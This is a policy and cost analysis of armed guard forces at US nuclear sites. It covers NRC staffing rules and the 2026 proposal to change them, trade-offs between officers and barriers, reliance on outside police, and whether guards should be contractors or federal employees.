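The NRC requires at least ten armed responders at a nuclear power reactor site. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, each company must also determine how many its site needs to defeat the design basis threat and write that number into its security plan. These responders must all be inside the protected area at all times and have no conflicting duties. Other armed officers on the site can reinforce them, and the company needs procedures for restoring the planned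 number if it falls short.

A site may need more than ten officers because they have to be in the right place. Suppose six officers in position give acceptable odds, as estimated with a combat model, and attackers could head for either of two buildings on opposite sides of the plant. If officers can't cross the plant in time, the site needs six at each building, or twelve in all. If one group of firing positions covers both approaches, six may be enough for the fight, though the rule still requires ten.

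Knowing what attackers must destroy can reduce the number of officers a site needs. The regulation requires companies to identify target sets, which are combinations of equipment whose loss together would lead to serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. Guards can prevent that damage by protecting one item in each set, so if the same pump room appears in every set, protecting that room is enough. If the sets have nothing in common, the guards must hold at least one place for each.

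Planners also need to allow for losses. A plan that requires all ten responders to reach their positions fails if attackers shoot one on the way, or if one is on the far side of a locked door. The allowance depends on the site, and planners can test it by removing an officer from the combat model and running it again.

The proposal the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in June 2026 would remove the minimum of ten and let each company set its own. Companies could also rely partly or wholly on armed responders from outside the site, though relying on them wholly would require the commissioners' prior approval.

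I think existing plants should keep some minimum number of armed officers, even if ten is not exactly the right one. An inspector can count ten people, whereas a company that wanted to employ seven would have to justify that number with a neutralization estimate, which is the weakest part of the calculation, and would save money if the estimate were optimistic. There is also a reasonable case for dropping the minimum, because it is the same for a site with one reactor as for a site with three, and a plant can't go below ten even if its barriers could hold attackers for an hour.

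### Turning posts into people

A site must employ far more than ten responders to keep ten on duty around the clock. Each post must be filled for 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. A full-time officer on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours a year, but leave, holidays, sickness and training might take 280 of them, which leaves about 1,800 at the post. Dividing 8,760 by 1,800 gives 4.9 people per post, so ten responders on duty require about 49 employees.

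A shift roster gives the same answer. With twelve-hour shifts, a site can rotate four crews of ten, forty officers in all, but each officer would have to work 2,190 hours a year and never miss a shift. Nine more officers cover the absences and bring the average down to 1,800 hours.

The force also needs people besides the responders. The NRC's rule requires two alarm stations with an operator in each at all times, someone on site with the authority to direct the force, and a person in a bullet-resistant booth who controls the final entry into the protected area. Vehicle searches at the outer checkpoints need at least two people, one of whom is armed and keeps watch. The table gives an illustrative payroll for a site with the minimum ten responders and one vehicle checkpoint open twelve hours a day on weekdays.

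| Job | On duty at once | Hours to fill per year | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | 10 | 87,600 | 48.7 |
| Alarm station operators | 2 | 17,520 | 9.7 |
| Person directing the force | 1 | 8,760 | 4.9 |
| Final entry control | 1 | 8,760 | 4.9 |
| Vehicle search | 2 | 6,240 | 3.5 |
| Total | 16 | 128,880 | 71.6 |

The total leaves out instructors, managers, escorts and the armed patrols that the rule also requires. Opening hours affect the total because keeping two people at a part-time checkpoint requires fewer hires than keeping one person at a post that never closes.

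The result is quite sensitive to the 1,800 hours. If each officer spends another 100 hours a year in training, ten responders require about 52 employees instead of 49. If overtime raises each officer's hours at the post to 2,200, about 40 are enough, but they will be more tired. If one position in ten is empty or filled by a recruit who has not yet qualified, the site needs about 54 positions to have 49 usable officers. If it budgets for only 49, it will have to close posts or pay overtime to keep them open.

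## Trading officers against barriers and remote weapons

Each added post commits the site to paying about five people for as long as the post stays open, while a steel door is mostly a one-time cost. Sites therefore look for ways to replace officers with barriers, armor and machines, but they save money only if they close posts.

### What a protective force costs

Some of the most detailed public figures come from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy's weapons agency. The department's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1,305.8 million for security, a little under 5% of the weapons budget. Guards account for more than half of the security request.

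| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | 544.7 | 666.0 | 689.1 |
| Physical security systems | 190.1 | 235.4 | 251.4 |
| Other security | 349.3 | 344.0 | 365.3 |
| Total | 1,084.1 | 1,245.4 | 1,305.8 |
| Protective forces' share | 50% | 53% | 53% |

NNSA spends roughly $300,000 a year on each of its more than 2,200 officers. That covers training, testing, weapons, ammunition, vehicles and facilities as well as pay.

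Spending on protective forces rose by $121 million, or 22%, between 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, total security funding at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where NNSA is building a plutonium plant, rose from $9.9 million to $131.1 million. Much of the growth probably came from that one site, so it does not show that guards became 22% more expensive everywhere. NNSA attributes the smaller increase for 2027 partly to expanding work and partly to higher labor rates.

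### Comparing a post with a barrier

Planners compare a yearly cost with a one-time cost by converting the yearly cost into a present value, the sum that would cover all the payments if the site set it aside today and earned interest on it. At 5% interest over 20 years, the present value is 12.46 times the annual cost.

Suppose an officer costs $120,000 a year in pay and benefits. At about 4.87 officers per post, a post costs about $584,000 a year, which has a present value of about $7.3 million over 20 years. A barrier that lets the site close two posts is therefore worth up to $14.6 million. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

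| Change | Most the barrier is worth |
|---|---|
| None | $14.6 million |
| Officers' cost rises 3% a year | $18.6 million |
| Posts close three years after the site pays | $12.6 million |
| Upkeep costs 3% of the barrier's price each year | $10.6 million |
| Barrier lasts ten years | $9.0 million |
| Only one post closes | $7.3 million |

Rising costs are a realistic assumption. NNSA expects to spend $770.1 million on protective forces in 2031, which implies growth of about 2.8% a year from the 2027 request, though some of the increase is for new work.

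The $120,000 figure may be too low for a weapons site. At NNSA's average of $300,000 per officer, staffing one post costs about $18 million in present value. But that average overstates what a site saves by closing a post, because the site still needs its shooting range and most of its instructors. The real saving per officer is probably between $120,000 and $300,000.

In 2003, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's own group, estimated that defending power reactors against one disputed weapon would cost up to $2 million a year per site, on top of an initial outlay of at most $7 million. Over 20 years, the yearly costs have a present value of about $25 million, several times the initial outlay.

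Barriers and electronics have yearly costs too, so a planner who budgets for a sensor fence only in the first year will underestimate its cost. NNSA requests $251.4 million for physical security systems, including sensors, access control, barriers and defenses against drones. The Department of Energy says some of this equipment is well past its design life, so it needs more maintenance and testing. NNSA is also replacing Argus, its aging central security system, with Caerus.

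### What each substitute can replace

Hardened doors and vaults give officers more time after an alarm, so they can come from farther away. In the earlier example, a plant needed six officers at each of two buildings. If new doors held attackers long enough, six officers could cover both buildings, and the plant could close six posts and save nearly $44 million over 20 years. A power reactor could close only two of the twelve posts, saving $14.6 million, because the NRC currently requires at least ten armed responders.

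Activated delay systems, such as sticky foam and cold smoke, deploy only when an operator or a sensor triggers them. They suit rooms where people work every day, since a permanent barrier that provided the same delay would obstruct the work. But they depend on a timely alarm and a working trigger. Smoke can also blind responding officers, and a false activation may shut down a production room and endanger staff inside.

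An armored position protects the officer in it, which matters most in the first seconds of a gunfight, when few other officers have arrived. It raises the defenders' chance of winning but doesn't slow the attackers. Someone still has to occupy it, so it reduces staffing only if the planner can cut an officer who was included to allow for losses. It also covers only the ground visible from it, and attackers may choose another route.

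A remotely operated weapon is a gun on a motorized mount with cameras, which an officer aims and fires from a protected room. One operator can switch between several mounts around the site without leaving the room, so these weapons can replace officers who would otherwise wait in towers. However, an operator can aim only one gun at a time, so one operator with three guns can't replace three officers if attackers come from three sides. The guns also depend on power and a data link, and someone has to go outside to reload or repair them. They can't search a building, arrest an intruder or retake a room, so the site still needs people for containment and recapture.

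These substitutes also affect what kind of officer a site needs. The Department of Energy's *Protective Force Personnel Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards* (2012) explained that since 1993 the department had relied more on technology, vehicles and firepower, and less on officers' ability to run. It therefore proposed a separate fitness standard, with no running test, for armed officers at fixed posts. The department wanted to keep experienced officers, partly because it had already paid for their background investigations and training. Older officers may be very good at operating remote weapons even if they can no longer sprint.

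### Consolidation at Y-12

A site can also reduce the number of places its officers must defend. A member of Congress opened a U.S. House of Representatives (2004) hearing by complaining that DOE kept nuclear material in too many facilities, many of them old, above ground and scattered around crowded World War II plants. Removing the material saves the most. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Government Reform Subcommittee* puts the security savings from removing one research reactor's uranium fuel from Sandia at over $30 million a year. That would pay for about 20 posts at NNSA's current average cost per officer.

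DOE has tried consolidation on a large scale at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which processes and stores highly enriched uranium. In 1998, DOE decided that the plant needed a new storage building. The original design was a concrete bunker with earth covering its roof and three sides, but the plant's contractor replaced it with an above-ground building. According to Brian, DOE approved the change because the contractor estimated that it would improve security and save money.

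The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Design of the Uranium Storage Facility at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2004) found that NNSA had adopted the new design without adequately updating its cost-benefit analysis, and risked spending at least $25 million more than necessary. The auditors recommended that NNSA update its assumptions and reconsider. According to Brian, they also concluded that the new design would be less secure.

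In 2006, POGO reported that the building would take most of the weapons quantities of uranium then stored in five above-ground buildings. A second building, the Uranium Processing Facility, would hold the rest. POGO preferred a single underground or earth-covered building and faster dilution of 174 metric tons of surplus uranium. It estimated that its proposals for Y-12 would save $1.2 billion to $1.67 billion. POGO is a campaign group, and no audit has confirmed its estimate.

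The second building is still unfinished. NNSA now expects it to cost $10.35 billion and to be complete in January 2032, and blames the delays partly on its own optimistic planning. Most of that money pays for a factory, so the total isn't a fair measure of what the security benefit costs. But the Department of Energy says the building it will replace doesn't meet modern security standards. Y-12 must protect both buildings until the move is complete.

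Y-12 has also shrunk the fenced area around its most sensitive buildings. In 2021, the Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 32 No. 16* described a $160 million project to remove about 70 of the area's 150 acres by July 2025. NNSA (2026) announced the project's completion in June 2026, about a year late. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12* puts the cost at $260 million. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work, but if they do, the cost rose by more than 60%.

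NNSA projects savings of $300 million to $500 million, mainly from cheaper demolition, because workers no longer need security clearances to tear down old buildings that are now outside the fence. If the savings arrive evenly over 20 years and NNSA has not already discounted them, their present value is about $187 million to $312 million. The lower figure would not cover the project's $260 million cost. But the project also gave the plant new perimeter sensors and a new entrance, which it might have had to buy anyway.

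Neither announcement gives the number of guard posts saved. To pay for itself through guard savings alone, the project would have to close about 36 posts at the illustrative rate, or 14 at NNSA's average cost per officer. Shrinking the fenced area seems unlikely to eliminate that many. If the area kept the same shape, removing 70 of 150 acres would shorten the fence by only about 27%, and officers would still have to defend the same buildings.

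### The case for keeping the officers

A vault that takes an hour to open is useful only if responders arrive within the hour and can win the fight. Planners who replace officers with barriers usually mean to keep some responders, so they need to know how many officers a given delay can replace. In the earlier worked example, adding 120 seconds of delay raised the probability of interruption from 0.778 to 0.844. With the probability of neutralization at 0.80, system effectiveness rose from 0.622 to 0.675. If the site then closes posts and the probability of neutralization falls to 0.70, effectiveness drops to 0.59, which is worse than before it bought the barrier. The site breaks even when the probability of neutralization is about 0.74. Two experienced people can disagree about that probability by more than the 0.06 between 0.80 and 0.74, so a planner could make almost any cut look safe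 on paper.

Equipment also fails, and the Y-12 nuclear facility is the best-known example. Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, reached the new uranium storage building and defaced its outer wall. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that officers did not see them until they had cut through three fences. The plant planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Security Magazine's *Audit Finds Multiple Security Lapses at Y-12 Nuclear Facility*, citing the New York Times, reported that much of the security equipment was broken and that managers knew it.

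NNSA then bought more equipment. POGO's *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, summarizing a later Inspector General's report, put the cost of the new security systems at $50 million and criticized NNSA for still not getting the guards and sensors to work together. POGO's summary is blunter than an auditor's would be, but the problem is serious, because if officers can't rely on the alarms, they lose the extra time the barriers were supposed to give them.

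The same incident weakens the case for relying on more officers. According to POGO, the alarms sounded, but only one guard came, 20 minutes later. Officers who heard the activists hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers. At a U.S. House hearing, a member cited reports that the first officer on the scene had not responded with appropriate urgency. Ten more officers who had learned to ignore alarms might have done no better, whereas repairing the cameras and reducing false alarms would have helped the officers already on duty.

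The strongest practical objection to relying on barriers is that they are hard to change. DOE revised its threat policy in 2003, 2004 and 2005, and a site can retrain or move officers much faster than it can rebuild a vault. Retrofitting an existing plant is also expensive, because production has to continue during construction and guards must cover any gap in the fence. These are good reasons to design the barriers before construction starts, but they don't show that officers can make up for a bad building. In 2006, POGO reported that Y-12 could not meet the 2003 threat policy and that the Energy Secretary had waived the requirement. POGO considered the new storage building a long-overdue security improvement for the site.

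A cautious site would install the barrier, test it with the existing force, and close posts only after the tests succeed. It would also plan for breakdowns. If a remote weapon that replaced two posts is out of service 5% of the time, the site has to cover 876 hours a year across the two posts, about half of one officer's working year. That costs much less than staffing two permanent posts, but breakdowns may come without warning, so the site needs qualified officers it can call in at short notice.

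## Relying on police and military from outside the site

A site can also plan to rely on outside police and soldiers. Police cost it almost nothing until it needs them, and they become more useful the longer an attack lasts. They can close roads, surround a building, chase thieves and look for accomplices. A specialist tactical team can retake a building that the guards have lost. Soldiers can bring heavier weapons, helicopters and bomb-disposal teams, but they usually wait for a request from civil authorities, and their base may be hours away.

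The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would make outside help part of the security plan for some nuclear material. Sites with Category II material would have to delay a large theft long enough for responders to impede it, and call local police to recover anything stolen.

Outside responders can rarely arrive before a fast attack ends. The attackers in Sandia's sabotage exercise needed 320 seconds, and few police departments could get even one car to a remote plant in that time.

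### Where the minutes go

A police response time often means the time from dispatch to arrival, but a site has to count from the first alarm to the moment officers can affect the attack. An alarm operator checks that the alarm is real and calls the police. A dispatcher works out what is happening and finds someone to send. The officers then travel, learn where the attackers are, and get through the site's own fences and locked doors. These are illustrative times for a rural site:

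| Stage | First patrol car (minutes) | Tactical team (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Call the police | 2 | 2 |
| Dispatch | 2 | 5 |
| Assemble and collect equipment | 0 | 35 |
| Travel | 12 | 25 |
| Briefing at the site | 1 | 10 |
| Entry | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 83 |

The patrol car takes about four times as long to arrive as Sandia's attackers needed. It probably carries one or two officers, and in the combat model's example, three officers facing six attackers had about a 5% chance of winning. Patrol officers who drive straight in will therefore probably lose. They can do more good by blocking the exit road, reporting what they see and guiding others in.

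The tactical team might win, but it needs almost an hour and a half. Assembly takes longest, because members of these teams often have other police jobs and may be off duty. Maps and joint drills could remove most of the briefing time and some of the entry time, but they can't shorten the journey.

Barriers would have to hold the attackers until the team arrives. Suppose the barriers last an average of 90 minutes after the alarm, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the team's 83-minute arrival time has a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The same method used for on-site officers gives the team only about a 62% chance of arriving in time. To raise that to 95%, the barriers would have to last an average of about 120 minutes.

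The team must also be available. If it is busy elsewhere one time in ten, the chance of a timely arrival falls from 0.95 to 0.855, even with the stronger barriers. Attackers can make the team more likely to be busy by staging a distraction.

### Attacks from outside the fence

Barriers don't delay attackers who can do their damage from outside. In the 2013 shooting at the Metcalf electrical substation in California, rifle fire from outside the fence damaged transformers. In such an attack, the first shot may be the first warning. If the shooters leave after fifteen minutes, the first patrol car in the table arrives six minutes after they have gone, and the tactical team also arrives too late to stop them.

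Guards inside the fence are closer, but a force positioned to defend a few doors may not be able to reach the shooters either. Spare parts and walls that hide the equipment from view may help more than extra guards or outside responders.

Police1's October 2026 article *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* gives a more extreme example. It cites a Reuters report that a Ukrainian drone strike on October 8 caused a fire and halted operations at a Yandex data center in Russia. The building housed two of the company's AI supercomputers, which police patrols could not have protected from such an attack.

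### What to settle before an attack

A site and its local police need to decide who commands once both forces are at the site, and when command passes from one to the other. The police need maps, a way to open locked doors, and warnings about radiation and about rooms where a stray bullet could cause the damage the attackers want. Guards and police also need a way to recognize each other, since both will be armed and the attackers may be wearing uniforms.

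Radios are a common-sense example of why agreements need drills. If the guards and the police use different radio systems, the site can keep spare radios at the gate for the police. This is cheap, but it fails if the radios aren't charged or the night-shift officers have never used one. Tours of the site also need repeating, because officers transfer and buildings change.

The NRC's proposal would require companies to keep current agreements with police that include estimated response times and capabilities, though only "to the extent practicable", and to audit the police's commitments. At least one alarm station would have to remain able to call for outside help after any single act by the reference attackers. Police on official duty could enter the protected area without a search, which would save time, but guards would have to be sure who they are.

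The proposal could also make coordination harder by letting plants use technology, without the NRC's prior approval, in place of the person on site who directs the security force. Arriving police might then have to deal with a commander who is somewhere else.

No agreement can guarantee that officers will come. The NRC licenses power companies, not police departments, so it can't order a sheriff to attend a drill or keep a team in reserve.

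### Letting police replace armed responders

At today's reactors, police add to the company's own force. They don't count toward the minimum of ten armed responders.

The push for alternatives started with advanced reactors, meaning small modular reactors and designs that don't use ordinary water as today's plants do. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, the commissioners approved work on new security rules for these reactors in 2018. The proposed rule, the NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024), came out six years later. The NRC's *Guidance for Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Small Modular Reactors* (2024) explains that these plants might qualify because they are small and many may rely on passive safety features that work without human action.

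Such features could give police more time. If a reactor's fuel would take days to overheat, retaking the site would be enough, and a team that takes 83 minutes would be fast enough. But this works only if the attackers can't release radioactive material directly, for example by using explosives on the fuel or the structures around it.

Cost is also a strong argument for relying on outside forces. At the illustrative rate used earlier, ten guard posts cost about $5.8 million a year. If a reactor runs 90% of the time, that adds about 74 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor and almost $15 for a 50-megawatt one.

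PRIA's *Nuclear Plants May Soon Rely on Local Cops for Security*, a brief summary of a federal notice, describes a proposal to let plants count police response times in their security plans, with comments due by March 3, 2025. The proposal predates Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed that May. The order directed the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks.

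The NRC's June 2026 proposal would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let existing plants, as well as advanced reactors, use armed responders from outside the site. The NRC expects the proposal's alternatives to suit mostly new designs that have security built in.

A company choosing this option would have to explain the outside responders' role in enough detail for the NRC to judge whether the plan would work. It would have to delay attackers long enough for the responders to arrive and defeat the design basis threat, and arrange the response in layers so that no single failure left the plant defenseless. It would also need a substitute for times when the police were unavailable. A plant that depended on one tactical team would probably not meet these conditions, because the team could be busy with a hostage siege elsewhere in the county.

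The conditions on the police are looser. The NRC's training and qualification rules for armed responders would not apply to them, though companies would have to give them information about the plant and offer periodic training. Companies would also have to include police in their performance evaluations, which they could do only if the police cooperated.

The approval threshold is also odd. A plan would need the commissioners' approval if it relied entirely on outside responders, but apparently not if it kept two armed responders on site and left most of the fighting to the police, even though the two plans might offer similar protection. The NRC says it would check changes at existing plants through inspections.

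### When a plant might need no armed responders

The proposal would also let companies adopt a different security goal. Plants must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the alternative, they would have to prevent any radioactive release above set dose limits.

A company that chose this goal would look for "achievable target sets". These are sets of equipment that the reference attackers could disable, causing a release above the limits that nobody could prevent even after the attackers had been stopped. The result would determine which rules applied:

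| Result of the analysis | Security rules that apply |
|---|---|
| No achievable target sets, even if nobody detects or fights the attackers | Exempt from the rest of the main reactor security rule, but not from separate rules on matters such as cybersecurity and staff access |
| No achievable target sets, but only because guards, police or operators act | The parts of the main rule needed to make sure those people can act in time |
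| At least one achievable target set | The main rule in full |

The first result is the most attractive to designers because it could remove the need for armed responders to prevent sabotage. New reactors may already have a similar option under Part 53, a separate licensing route that took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Requirements for Physical Protection of Licensed Activities* (2024), a draft that predates the final rule, exempted plants from the sabotage requirements if doses outside the site would stay below the limits after an attack. The analysis had to assume that cooling systems failed and operators could do nothing to help.

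This makes the dose calculation very important. Engineers studying ordinary accidents can estimate how often pumps fail, but attackers choose what to break, and may break several things at once that would almost never fail together by chance. The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors Proposed Rule* records four problems that a member of the NRC's security staff raised with the 2024 proposal's rules on which plants would qualify and how they would prove it. The 2024 draft guidance for advanced reactors didn't require companies to submit the supporting analysis to the NRC, but they had to keep it for inspectors.

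### Critics and current status

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that police are a poor substitute for trained plant guards because other emergencies could delay them and they lack the resources and training to fight modern terrorists. He also objects that the new goal would tolerate attacks that release more radioactive material than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did.

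His organization's statement says that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely solely on local police, but it doesn't mention that this would require the commissioners' approval and enough delay. Those conditions address part of his criticism, but not his point about competing emergencies, because a company can promise to have a substitute ready but can't control when the police are busy. The organization did welcome one part of the proposal, the stronger protection against theft of certain reactor fuels that could help terrorists make a weapon.

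The proposal does not appear to be final, so the ten-responder minimum still seems to apply to existing plants. Comments closed on July 27, 2026, and in October FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the NRC had called a different rule "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" after the executive order. Even if the proposal becomes final, plants that comply with the present rules could keep their current forces.

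A system with fewer fixed requirements depends more on the people who review each plan, and the NRC is losing some of them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the agency's most senior and experienced, according to FedScoop. Lyman says the NRC has also eliminated the office it set up after September 11 to handle nuclear security. An inspector with little experience may struggle to judge whether a sheriff's team could reach a plant and defeat the attackers.

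### Are police ready for data centers?

The Police1 article raises the same problem for data centers. Its author, who has spent decades in policing and national security, says discussions about a new data center usually cover jobs, taxes, electricity and water, and asks whether anyone has consulted the police chief or sheriff about what officers would need in an emergency. Otherwise, the first officer to arrive may not know why the building matters.

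A company's security plan may cover only its own staff and systems, which leaves open how the company would work with outside police. If a site had a security threat and an unexplained outage at the same time, police would be trying to assess the threat while the operator tried to restore service, which could destroy evidence. Someone would have to decide whether the investigation or the repair comes first, who can let officers in, and what officers may learn about the operator's customers.

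Mike Chapman, sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centers, wants operators and emergency services to agree on procedures and then test them. He suggests checking whether dispatchers can reach the right person at 2 a.m., whether officers can get in, and how everyone will communicate if normal systems fail. Each problem found should then have a person responsible for fixing it and a deadline.

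These are sensible tests, and the article makes a good case against assuming the police are ready. But it includes no survey of police departments and no response times, so it doesn't show how many departments are unprepared.

The author also wants operators to help with training, exercises and equipment, starting before construction. That seems fair, since a large company may depend on a department with only a handful of officers available. But training doesn't increase the number of officers on duty at night. Closer ties with operators also carry a risk when residents oppose a data center, and the author warns police not to treat lawful opposition as a security threat.

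## Choosing who employs the guards

For its on-site guards, a high-value site can hire a security company, employ its own staff, use officers who work for the national government, or pay for a police force that specializes in such sites. The choice affects who can give the guards orders, who pays their pensions, and who takes the blame after a failure. The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts and national laws vary.

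| | Security contractor | Operator's own staff | Federal officers | Dedicated police force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Through a contract, which may need amending for new duties | Direct | Direct for the agency, indirect for the operator | The chief officer commands and the operator negotiates |
| Cost | Open to competition, but includes the company's fee | No fee, but the operator carries the pensions | Government pay scales and pensions | Operators may pay, but have no rival supplier |
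| Career length | A guard may change employer when the contract does | A guard may move to another job at the site | Transfers between sites, with early retirement only if the law allows it | Promotion and transfer within the force |
| Strikes (US law for the first three) | Legal once the labor agreement expires | Legal once the labor agreement expires | Illegal | Usually illegal |
| Accountability | The client can replace the company | The operator judges its own guards | The agency runs the guards and may also inspect them | A public authority oversees the force |

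Companies operate US nuclear weapons sites under contract to DOE, so even in-house guards there are private employees. DOE has considered several times whether the guards should work for the government instead.

### Three kinds of contract at six sites

The most thorough public comparison is a January 2010 GAO study that Congress ordered in a 2008 defense law. It covered the six sites that expected to keep weapons-grade material for the foreseeable future. In September 2008, those sites had 2,339 unionized officers and 376 non-union supervisors.

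The guards all worked for private companies. At Y-12, the Nevada Test Site and Savannah River, the government hired a security company under a contract separate from the operator's. At Los Alamos, the operator hired the security company as a subcontractor. At Pantex and the Idaho National Laboratory, the operator employed the guards itself.

Each site negotiated its own pay and mostly chose its own equipment. Officers whose main job was mobile combat could earn at most $22.64 an hour in Idaho and $25.14 at Los Alamos, before overtime. The six forces used three models of handgun and four types of grenade launcher, and their basic training lasted from 9 to 16 weeks. These differences made it hard for one site to lend officers to another in an emergency, though some variety makes sense because Pantex is on a flat plateau and Los Alamos is among canyons.

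### Fitness and pensions

The officers' main complaint was that the job was getting harder to keep until retirement age. After an internal review in 2004, DOE wanted guards who could move and fight like a small military unit. Each year, officers in mobile roles had to run a mile within eight and a half minutes. Those who no longer could were able to apply for a fixed post, which at the time required a half-mile run, or for an unarmed job, often at lower pay. The six sites had only 110 unarmed jobs, less than 5% of the total, and a contractor's official and a union representative told GAO that budget cuts had eliminated some.

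DOE was also trying to limit what it would owe contractors' retired employees. By September 2008 only Y-12 and Nevada offered new guards a pension with a guaranteed monthly payment, and Nevada closed its plan to new recruits after negotiations in 2009. New guards elsewhere got savings plans, whose value depends on contributions and investment returns. Guards could therefore become too slow for the job years before they could afford to retire.

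Letting guards retire earlier would keep the force younger, but the sites would have to pay for more recruits as well as extra years of pension. If all 2,339 officers served for 30 years, the sites would need about 78 recruits a year to replace retirees. With 20-year careers they would need about 117, and each recruit needs a background investigation and basic training.

### The 2007 strike at Pantex

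These grievances led to a strike in 2007 at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, where the operator had at first decided that every armed post required the tougher fitness standard. About 500 guards, by ExchangeMonitor's count, stayed out for 44 days. An opening statement in *Senate Hearing 111-893* named the combination of harder physical requirements and shrinking retirement benefits as an underlying cause. The settlement allowed some officers to meet the easier standard, and DOE withdrew its 2006 policy on contractors' pensions.

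The striking guards were the operator's own employees, so bringing guards in-house doesn't prevent strikes. It also didn't end disputes at Pantex. ExchangeMonitor reported that the operator later suspended officers it accused of calling in sick together to avoid a drill, though their union denied the accusation.

A site that may face a strike needs a contingency force, meaning qualified replacements who can take over the posts at short notice. If 500 officers each work 1,800 hours a year, they provide about 17,300 hours of guard duty a week. About 240 replacements could cover the same hours by working six twelve-hour shifts a week. They could sustain that for a few days, but they would be exhausted by the sixth week, and they would not know the buildings when they started.

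NNSA flew in replacement guards and put them up in hotels. Its security chief, William Desmond, told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that DOE could withstand the strike indefinitely and had saved about $200,000 because it wasn't paying the strikers. Glenn Podonsky, who ran DOE's security office, told senators that Pantex was well defended but that a long strike could erode security there. Union and watchdog officials said security was already deteriorating.

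The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Memorandum* (2007) records allegations that officials had not provided properly trained replacement guards. Although an allegation doesn't establish that the replacements were poorly trained, training is what matters most in a contingency force. A site can check it beforehand by giving the replacements the same tests as the regular guards.

POGO (2007) wanted Pantex to stop work on weapons parts and leave them in their vaults until the strike ended. Pantex kept operating. Stopping would have delayed production, but guards new to the site can defend material in a locked vault more easily than material on a workbench. A labor agreement's expiration date is usually known well in advance, so a site could plan both the replacement guards and a pause in work around it, though attackers could also find out the date.

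### The federal agents who move weapons by road

A coalition of guard unions wanted its members to become federal employees, with NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation as the model. That office's federal agents guard the armed convoys that carry nuclear weapons and weapons material between sites. The figures below are from GAO's study and describe September 2008.

| | Site guards | Transport agents |
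|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,339 | 363 |
| Employer | Private companies | NNSA |
| Basic training | 9 to 16 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Top hourly pay for armed officers | $22.64 to $26.11 | $30.90 |
| Collective bargaining | Separately at each site | None |
| Early retirement | Nothing comparable | At 50, after 20 years' service |

The agents' terms come with a harder job. They travel up to 15 days a month, need a commercial driver's license, and must meet the tougher fitness standard throughout their careers. They also spend about a third of their time in training, which would be very expensive at a fixed site. Suppose a guard is paid for 2,080 hours a year, of which leave and sickness take 200. If training took a third of the paid hours, about 1,190 would remain for guard duty, and each round-the-clock post would need 7.4 people instead of 4.9.

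The agents were federal employees, but they didn't at first qualify for early retirement because they didn't meet the legal definition of law enforcement officers. DOE had to ask Congress for a special law, which passed in 1998. Crediting the agents' earlier service cost DOE about $18 million over four years.

### Why DOE kept its contractors

DOE had considered federalizing its guards several times. A 1992 review found no clear evidence that a federal force would save much money or improve security. A 1997 report raised concerns about aging guards and about finding enough people during a strike, but favored keeping contractors. In 2004 a study group recommended federalization, but DOE didn't act on it. POGO (2007) quotes a 2004 memorandum arguing that people "asked to die or to kill for one's country" deserve the government's full involvement and support. This is a serious argument about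 fairness, but it doesn't show that federal guards would fight better.

GAO compared the options on five criteria that DOE, contractors and unions had used: recruiting and keeping good officers, uniformity across sites, oversight, strikes, and cost. It found that no option was clearly best. Managers believed that contractors could hire and dismiss people faster. Federal guards could not legally strike and could transfer more easily between sites, but control from headquarters might interfere with a site's work.

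Several of the differences did not depend on who employed the guards. DOE could improve contract guards' pensions without making them federal employees and buy the same equipment for everyone. NNSA expected standardized purchasing to save 20% on items such as vehicles, weapons and ammunition by 2013.

GAO could not reliably estimate the cost of a federal guard force because nobody had decided whether it would keep using as much overtime or hire more people. Overtime could make up as much as half of what guards earned for hours worked.

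Moving to federal employment would also have been hard on the guards who were asking for it. Under existing law, top pay would have been lower for most of them, and some would have needed up to 18 years to reach it, compared with three or fewer under most union agreements. They would have had to compete for their own jobs, with veterans taking priority, and the federal job category for security guards did not include early retirement.

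Congress could have changed the retirement rule, but federal jobs with early retirement often have a maximum entry age of 37. Even with a waiver, a guard who switched at 45 would have had to work until 65 to complete 20 years of federal service. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment rules, strongly opposed counting guards' years with contractors. In Senate testimony, the Department of Energy noted that the transport agents had been an easier case because they were already federal employees.

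DOE and NNSA rejected federalization in January 2009, saying that the transition would be costly and would improve security little, if at all. That was plausible, but GAO had difficulty with the estimates, which suggests that the claim about cost was partly guesswork.

Instead, DOE set up a study group that included union representatives, and the group made 29 recommendations. Fourteen, such as expanding fitness programs and finding more posts for older officers, seemed possible within existing budgets. The others, including better and more portable pensions, needed money or new contracts. DOE quickly made the group permanent, but GAO found limited progress on the rest of the recommendations.

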